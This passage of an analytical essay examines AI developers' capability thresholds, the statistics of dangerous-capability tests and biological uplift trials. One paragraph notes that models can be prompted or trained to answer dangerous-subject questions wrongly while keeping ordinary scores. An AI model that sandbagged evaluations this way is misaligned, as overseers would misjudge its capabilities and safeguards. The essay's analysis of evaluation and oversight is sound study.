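It also replaced one threshold with a related "checkpoint". The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had set that threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threat. It later decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. Under the new version, a model that reached the checkpoint would need only more tests and faster preparation.

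The testing schedule was also a cutoff. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It said the delay had allowed staff to improve their elicitation. In the 2024 version, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That reason is sensible, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can revise one after missing a deadline.

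In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a plan to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to automating AI research but far from helping a state design new weapons, so a single scale would fit neither ability well. The company split its threshold for AI research into two and agreed to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

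Under the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. They had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely available methods for improving it after training.

For AI research, Anthropic could use an easier test and rule out the threshold if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This is another kind of buffer, since failing the test shows that a model cannot replace a researcher, but passing does not show that it can. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the lower research threshold with confidence, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted.

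Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 kept written capability thresholds but no longer paired future ones with fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to see as "overly rigid". It instead recommended that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument about the remaining risk. For example, if a model can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights.

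Developers can adapt an argument to a threat that nobody foresaw, which they cannot easily do with a checklist. But Anthropic accepts that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties, ideally under government regulation, to decide which arguments are adequate. No such system governs the whole industry, so for now Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

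Version 3.0 also changed who the thresholds apply to, separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations only if competitors' behaviour makes that feasible. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard. For AI that automates research, it promises measures such as detailed logs of its own development work and tests of the model's behaviour, but does not guarantee a level of safety.

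The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report assessing the models' abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the company has crossed any of its thresholds. They also have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

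Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on the assessment and on what to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Both must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets the state of the market influence the decision, but it requires approval from a higher authority.

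### The wording of a threshold can move too

Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has reworded its thresholds three times in less than five months. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

Automated research has been especially hard to define. A model reaches the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, or is likely to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

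The July revision addressed a case in which AI progress would slow to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools restore that pace. Research is then twice as fast as people could now manage alone, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but an equally careful company could have made the opposite one.

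OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for the same danger at five times the 2024 pace of progress, while Anthropic sets its threshold at twice an earlier pace. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, five ordinary years of progress in one year would increase effective compute 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for two years' progress in one. The two measures are not identical, and both companies have another way of finding that a model has automated research, but a gap this large is a reason to doubt that either number marks a natural boundary.

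This part of the analogy with 0.05 fits well. Benjamin's group could propose 0.005 because the evidence itself gives no reason to set the cutoff at 0.05, just as the gradual automation of research gives no obvious reason to set it at two or five. Unlike researchers who use an inherited convention, however, Anthropic keeps revising its threshold to track the danger it has in mind. The revisions may improve the threshold, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare one year's verdict with the next.

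### What the law requires

California and the European Union let developers choose their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, how they apply safeguards based on their assessments, and how they review those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The law allows thresholds with several tiers and does not set a score or capability at which release becomes illegal, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework.

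The EU's Code of Practice goes further on the decision itself by committing signatories to add a safety margin and to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. At least one of a signatory's risk tiers must be one that the model has not yet reached, though the company may use other criteria for risks that do not suit tiers. The company still decides where the tiers lie and what level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify those choices.

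OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to try to satisfy both sets of rules. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of human control over a model. It has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory, so a developer can meet a legal requirement for thresholds while having little idea where some of them should be.

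The legal framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its definition of severe harm, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework's figure for economic damage is at least a hundred times lower, yet its second and third tiers for cyberattacks and weapons have almost the same descriptions as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical capability thresholds.

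The same abilities may create both sizes of danger, but a threshold calculated from expected harm would normally move when the amount of harm that matters falls a hundredfold. The firm that mails costly offers to its customers would change its cutoff if the value of a sale fell that far. OpenAI's thresholds seem to come from a judgment about which abilities are worrying, and the harm figures roughly indicate what the company is worried about.

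### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern that process.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored just 52%, so the low scores were only partly due to some developers lagging behind others. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

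The second of those failures occurs even though METR lists plans to halt development among the common elements of these policies. A company can promise to stop if dangerous capabilities arrive before its safeguards are ready, without saying exactly which capabilities would require this. Such a promise has some value, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

These ratings measure the quality of documents, not how companies behave. A developer could be very careful despite having a vague framework, or could ignore an excellent one. Some developers have also changed their frameworks since, including Anthropic, which rewrote its own two months later. The emphasis on numerical limits is also debatable. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because the company could not measure it, and a framework should not get much credit for a number that nobody can check. The case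 for numbers is stronger for the amount of risk a company will accept, because the company chooses that amount rather than having to discover it.

### How binary is each of the three lines?

How much a test result establishes depends on which side of the cutoff it falls, and a high score establishes very little. After a high score, Google's staff investigate further, and OpenAI's panel can call for months of expert work before it reaches a finding. OpenAI acknowledges in its legal framework that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. Anthropic no longer publishes fixed cutoffs of this kind.

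If a model stays under OpenAI's indicative thresholds, the panel may conclude that it lacks High or Critical abilities and recommend no further action. The panel can look at other evidence, but it has less reason to do so when the model scores below the threshold on every automated test. This puts developers more at risk of the mistake in the bleeding trial, which is to treat a test's failure to find something as evidence that it is absent. The usual danger of the 0.05 cutoff in journals is the reverse, that researchers are too quick to make a claim once they get a significant result.

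The finding about the capability threshold is more openly binary. After weighing all the evidence, OpenAI's panel has to say either that a model has reached High or that it has not, even if the truth is somewhere in between. A request for more research can only postpone the answer. The frameworks also do not require the panel to attach a probability to its finding, so a model that has probably not reached a threshold can get the same label as one that is nowhere near it.

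Anthropic and OpenAI still sort models into two categories, but they have put doubtful cases in the more cautious one. These are cases where the results neither rule a capability out nor rule it in. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has done the same with some models "out of an abundance of caution", though it describes this as an example of a safety margin and not as a fixed rule.

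Statistically, this means choosing a different null hypothesis. A drug trial usually starts by assuming no effect, so a weak study tends to leave people believing there is none. Anthropic's 2025 rule started by assuming the model might be dangerous, and the developer needed good evidence to reject that assumption, so a weak test led to stronger safeguards. Halsey's equivalence tests put the burden of proof in the same place. Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument once a model has reached a threshold, but it lacks the same explicit rule for models that might have reached one.

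A developer can release a model to everyone, give it only to vetted users, add filters, keep it for internal use, or wait. It still has to decide, yes or no, whether the safeguards are adequate for a particular kind of release, but none of the three companies has a single number that determines the answer. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's executives have to judge whether the benefits justify the risk.

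These phrases leave room for judgment about costs and benefits, which critics of the 0.05 cutoff say a decision-maker should consider. They also let a company decide that whatever it has built is sufficient. A critique of the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". To address this, a company could state, for instance, how many hours of expert effort a filter must withstand, or what chance of a catastrophe it would accept, and still let its executives weigh the rest.

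## Can tests show which side of a threshold a model is on?

A developer that promises stronger safeguards for models above a threshold has to determine which models are above it. Its main evidence is test scores, which depend partly on luck. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a test includes only a sample of the tasks the developer could have written.

### What a score out of 50 can show

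Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it would succeed at 50% or more of a certain kind of task. The developer writes 50 independent tasks and counts the successes. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would average 25, but its score on any one test could easily be three or four higher or lower.

To conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, the developer needs a score so low that a model at the threshold would rarely get it. A model at the threshold has a 3.2% chance of 18 or fewer successes and a 5.9% chance of 19 or fewer. If the developer accepts a one-sided error rate of 5%, 18 or fewer successes are therefore enough to rule out crossing. By the same reasoning, 32 or more are enough to conclude that the model has crossed. Scores from 19 to 31 (38% to 62%) are inconclusive.

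A single cutoff at 25 would hide this zone. Models scoring 24 and 26 would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, 4 percentage points apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or about 10 points, so the gap is less than half a standard error. Two copies of the same model, with a true rate of 50%, would land on opposite sides about half the time. Treating the two scores as different would repeat the mistake in Gelman's example of the two studies.

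Adding tasks narrows the undecided zone. With 500 tasks, the developer could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold if it succeeded on 231 or fewer, and conclude that it had if it succeeded on 269 or more. The undecided zone would then run from about 46% to 54%. A model with a true rate of 60% would land in the undecided zone about two times in three on the shorter test and almost never on the longer one. But the zone's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

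The tasks also have to be independent. Suppose the 50 tasks are ten laboratory scenarios with five questions each, and a model gets all five right if it understands the scenario and all five wrong if it doesn't. The developer then has ten pieces of evidence instead of 50, and the standard error of the score is about 16 points instead of 7.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) give error bars for a test with this structure. They took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, asked AI agents what experiment to run next, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The top two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, with 95% intervals of 34% to 48% and 33% to 49%. Astra's interval is wider than the range of about 36% to 46% it would have if the 400 or so criteria were independent, presumably because an agent that misjudges a decision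 fails many of that decision's criteria together.

If a developer had set a test cutoff of 30% on these tasks, the intervals for Astra and Opus would be entirely above it, and the interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 13% to 24%, would be entirely below it. Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, which is under the cutoff, but its interval runs from 23% to 37%, so it could be on either side. The scores alone would not show that Grok's result is less certain than the other three. Each agent tried each task only once. Repeated runs would give a better estimate of how an agent does on these 20 decisions, but not of how it would do on others.

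### Which side has to prove its case?

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the null hypothesis was that a model is dangerous. A developer could instead assume that a model is safe until the evidence shows it is dangerous. The 50-task test shows how much this choice matters.

| Successes out of 50 | Verdict if the developer assumes safety | Verdict if the developer assumes danger |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
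| 19 to 31 | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| 32 or more | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |

Both columns use the same tasks, scores and 5% error rate, but their verdicts are opposite throughout the undecided zone. The typical mistakes are also opposite. A developer that assumes safety will wrongly clear a model with a true rate of 60% about two times in three, while one that assumes danger will put unnecessary safeguards on a model with a true rate of 40% just as often.

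The starting assumption matters more when the test is weaker. With only ten tasks, a developer that assumes safety needs nine successes to call a model dangerous, so it would clear a model with a true success rate of 70% about 85% of the time. A developer that assumes danger could clear a model only if it succeeded at no more than one task, so it would restrict a model with a true success rate of 30% equally often. A company that wants to release a model with few safeguards therefore benefits from testing badly if it can assume safety, but has a reason to test well if it must assume danger, at least if the model really is below the threshold.

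Amazon started from the assumption that the model was safe in a large study of whether it helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little relevant training for the study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Some wrote a plan using a search engine, some wrote one with the model's help, and others wrote one without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

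Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning the change in what people can do when they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" only if the same measure improves both between groups and between first and second drafts. Each improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and be at least 10% of the measure's scale.

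These conditions make a finding of danger more trustworthy, but they also make danger easier to miss. If the true improvement on some measure were exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate in each comparison would fall below 10% about half the time by chance, however many people took part. The study's many measures provided several chances to meet the conditions, but the conditions were hard to meet on any one measure.

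The model met Amazon's standard for material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon trained it further and updated its filters, the model no longer met the standard in a retest. In biology, where 139 people took part, Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift, meaning that the study did not demonstrate uplift by Amazon's standard. That result alone does not show that the data rule out a 10% improvement. Showing that would require a test that starts by assuming an improvement of at least 10% and checks whether the data contradict it.

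### How to show that an effect is small

Medical researchers have an established method for this, the non-inferiority trial. Suppose a new antibiotic has fewer side effects than the standard one, and doctors would switch to it if it cured nearly as many patients. Researchers first set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the new drug's cure rate is at least 5 points lower. They reject that hypothesis only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss of 5 points or more. An equivalence trial, which Halsey recommends to biologists, adds a second margin on the other side, so researchers must rule out a large difference in either direction.

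A developer that wants to rule out dangerous uplift needs only one margin, because it doesn't matter if the model makes attackers less successful. The null hypothesis is that the model raises their success rate by at least the margin, and a small study will usually fail to reject it. Testing this hypothesis protects against the error in the bleeding trial.

Ruling out a small increase in novices' success rate takes a large, expensive trial. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure without a model, and the model makes no difference. Researchers would need about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points, or about 110 in each group for an increase of 10 points. The largest wet-lab trial so far had about 76 people in each group and cost $1.9 million.

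Developers also have to judge for themselves how much uplift counts as "significant", as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. In May 2025 the frameworks measured uplift against different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used online resources from 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available at the time. A study that compares a model with today's internet may find little uplift even if the model helps much more than the tools available in 2021 did.

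Careless work also makes a trial more likely to find no effect. If people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, or people in the model group ignore theirs, the two groups will perform more alike. A drug company has a reason to prevent this carelessness because it makes a drug's benefits harder to show, but it helps a developer that is trying to show that its model is harmless.

### A trial in a real laboratory

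Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" of biological risk, without naming it. This was probably the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since Anthropic staff helped with that study and the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund it. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

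The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

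The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value for a benefit from AI was 0.76. The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters and experts surveyed beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The respondents' median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists were furthest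 off, predicting 30% and 40%.

### What "no significant difference" established

The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices from using the models. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

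The interval is more informative than the verdict because it includes a ratio of 2.15, the improvement the researchers had designed the trial to detect. So in relative terms, the main result does not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances.

In absolute terms, a standard 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. That excludes the 22-point gain in the researchers' plan and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' median predictions. For novices working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models, a developer could have claimed to have ruled out uplift as large as its margin if it had set that margin in advance at 10 points, but not if it had set it at a doubling.

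The trial was a superiority trial, designed to detect a benefit rather than rule one out, so nobody had set a margin. Anyone who picks a margin now can choose one that suits their argument. One argument for using the ratio is that doubling the success rate doubles how many people succeed in making a weapon, however small the original rate, if the same number try. One argument for using the absolute difference is that an increase from one in a million to two in a million may not justify costly safeguards. The choice between them depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do, which no laboratory trial measures.

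Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. The AI group had more successes than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks, including two outside the main outcome, and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025).

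Applying the 0.05 cutoff to these two results would suggest that AI helped regular attenders but not the group as a whole, although success rates differed by 17 percentage points among regular attenders and 14 in the whole group. Neither p-value is strong evidence. The researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who missed sessions loses some of the protection of random assignment.

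Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the three core tasks, it gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and a 78% probability that AI had helped. The same trial thus gives an estimate of 0.79 when counting only the nine people who finished, or 1.32 when the model also uses everyone else's results. The combined estimate uses more of the evidence, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another.

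Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is reasonable if "substantially" means the large effect that experts had predicted, but too strong if a doubling would count as substantial, since both intervals extend past a doubling.

### The same generation of models, tested on a computer

Another study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. Its 57 participants, all biology novices, worked on computer-based problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI models or with the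 internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to about 17% with it, a little more than threefold. The headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be a ratio of odds. The improvement is well outside what chance could explain. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the test sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

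The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A developer that saw only the computer study might conclude that these models had crossed a threshold for helping novices, while one that saw only the main result of the laboratory trial might conclude that they had not. The results are compatible because the participants did different tasks. Both studies provide evidence about the capability threshold, but neither measures it, and adding more participants would not change that.

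### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

The calculations for the 50-task test assumed that a score differs from a model's true ability only by chance. But a model that could succeed at 55% of the tasks with good prompts and tools might succeed at only 40% with a developer's poor ones. With 50 tasks, the developer would then wrongly rule out the capability about a third of the time. With 500 tasks, it would do so more than 99% of the time, because adding tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct for poor prompts and tools.

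Incomplete elicitation of this kind is common in studies with human participants. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result. Real attackers might be no more skilled than these participants, but they might have months to practise, or use software built by somebody else to make the model more helpful.

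A model may also behave differently because it is taking a test. Researchers have prompted and trained language models to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. If a model did this without anyone intending it, asking more questions would only narrow the confidence interval around a score that was too low. A refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does.

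Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found the exact questions from two of the eight test sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those sets. If a model could really solve 40% of tasks but had memorized the answers to a quarter of them, it would score about 55%, and a 500-task test would wrongly rule in the capability more than 70% of the time.

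Saturation is a different problem, because the score may be accurate. If a model succeeds at 48 of the 50 tasks, its true success rate is clearly far above 50%. But these tests are usually easier than the real activity, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model could do the real thing. Anthropic describes its position on biological weapons as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not a strong argument that the risk is high.

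A larger sample would do little to shrink this undecided zone. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies could use benchmarks to help rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A thousand more questions of the same kind would have confirmed that o3 was good at answering them, without showing whether it could help a novice complete the work.

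### From a test score to actual harm

Even a laboratory trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site's participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or avoid attention. They practised the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified, and the virus they made is easier to produce than influenza. These differences made the trial easier than a real attack, but the time limit and the ban on studying outside the sessions made it harder. Whether it was easier or harder overall is unknown, so a developer cannot correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

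Amazon's study covers more stages of an attack, including getting materials and avoiding the police, but it tests only written plans. The experts who graded the plans could only estimate whether they would work.

Parry and colleagues tried to measure how much a laboratory result should change an estimate of harm. Before the trial's results were known, they asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.7% for an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded.

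These are opinions about a rare event, and nobody can check them against a record of similar outbreaks. But the forecasters clearly did not treat the trial as decisive. Even a fivefold difference in the laboratory only roughly doubled their estimate of the danger, and a null result that surprised most of them lowered it by a third. If they are right, the trial is useful evidence about harm but falls well short of showing which side of a threshold a model is on.

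The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Anthropic gives such delays as a main reason its evidence on biology remains ambiguous. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported what had gone wrong in the DNA assembly task, on which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right pieces of DNA. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

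Choosing the pieces and the method requires no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. The new analysis suggests that much of the novices' difficulty came from such mistakes, although some observers had taken the trial as proof that novices lack a feel for laboratory work that no chatbot can supply. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of summer 2025, and a developer testing a model in late 2026 can only guess how far it still holds.

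## What have developers done when a model came near a threshold?

A developer with an inconclusive test result still has to choose safeguards and a release date. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to do this for models that might help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 OpenAI also had to do it for a model that could break into well-defended computer systems.

### Claude Opus 4 gets stronger safeguards as a precaution

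In 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not states. A model needed ASL-3 unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

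Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its leading model, was far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved on tasks that approximate work on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and expected to need practice at running them.

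Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. In May 2025 it released the model with those protections while it continued testing. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not close to the ASL-3 threshold.

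The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of filters, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous help. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need time to copy them out under that limit.

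Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. A false alarm would have done little harm, since the filters needed only moderate extra computing and the company expected them to block few legitimate requests. In February 2026 it was still using and improving the filters.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as though it had, and whether the distinction meant that the company had not technically broken its commitment. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but a precautionary label may let a company avoid other things it promised to do once a model reached a level, such as defining the tests for the next one.

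### ChatGPT agent gets a High rating without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, acknowledging in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is what the High threshold requires.

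Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave the reasoning in a social media post that Nolan quotes. He could not say for sure that the model had this ability, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious requests, automated monitors, and a process for sending flagged requests to experts.

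The tests were hard to interpret. A model that can browse the web may find an answer online, so a high score does not show that it could have solved the problem on its own. OpenAI also warned that its confidence intervals might be too narrow, because they reflected how much the model's results varied when it repeated the same problems, but not all the variation from using different problems.

ChatGPT agent may also not have been the first OpenAI model to deserve the rating. OpenAI released o3 in April without it, even though o3 had performed strongly compared with expert virologists. The later rating may reflect growing caution at OpenAI as much as a jump in ability.

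The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approved of the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* lists the High rating, given without definitive evidence of risk, among practices other developers could copy.

OpenAI used almost the same wording when it released GPT-5. In September 2026 it was still treating a new model, Astra, as High in biology on a precautionary basis, and said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. OpenAI had adopted the rating because the evidence was incomplete, and by then had kept it for 14 months, through several generations of models.

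### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that if a model reached a threshold, the company would strengthen its own safeguards and use its evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. Some of its models had clearly approached thresholds, but the company was often very unsure whether they had passed them.

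It gave the example of biology, where it said it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Neither the quick tests nor the laboratory trial it had supported showed whether the risk was low or high.

A single company can manage this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 as a precaution, and it found the cost reasonable. But it acknowledged that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for the whole industry to do the same. A competitor that does not want to pay for safeguards can reply that Anthropic has not shown its own models to be dangerous.

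Precaution also gets harder at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which judged that protecting a model's weights from theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had kept treating doubtful cases as though they had crossed, a model that only might have reached a high threshold could have required safeguards that no company can build alone. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy that month because of this difficulty, the ambiguity of the evidence and a political climate hostile to regulation.

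### OpenAI slows its work on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

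OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

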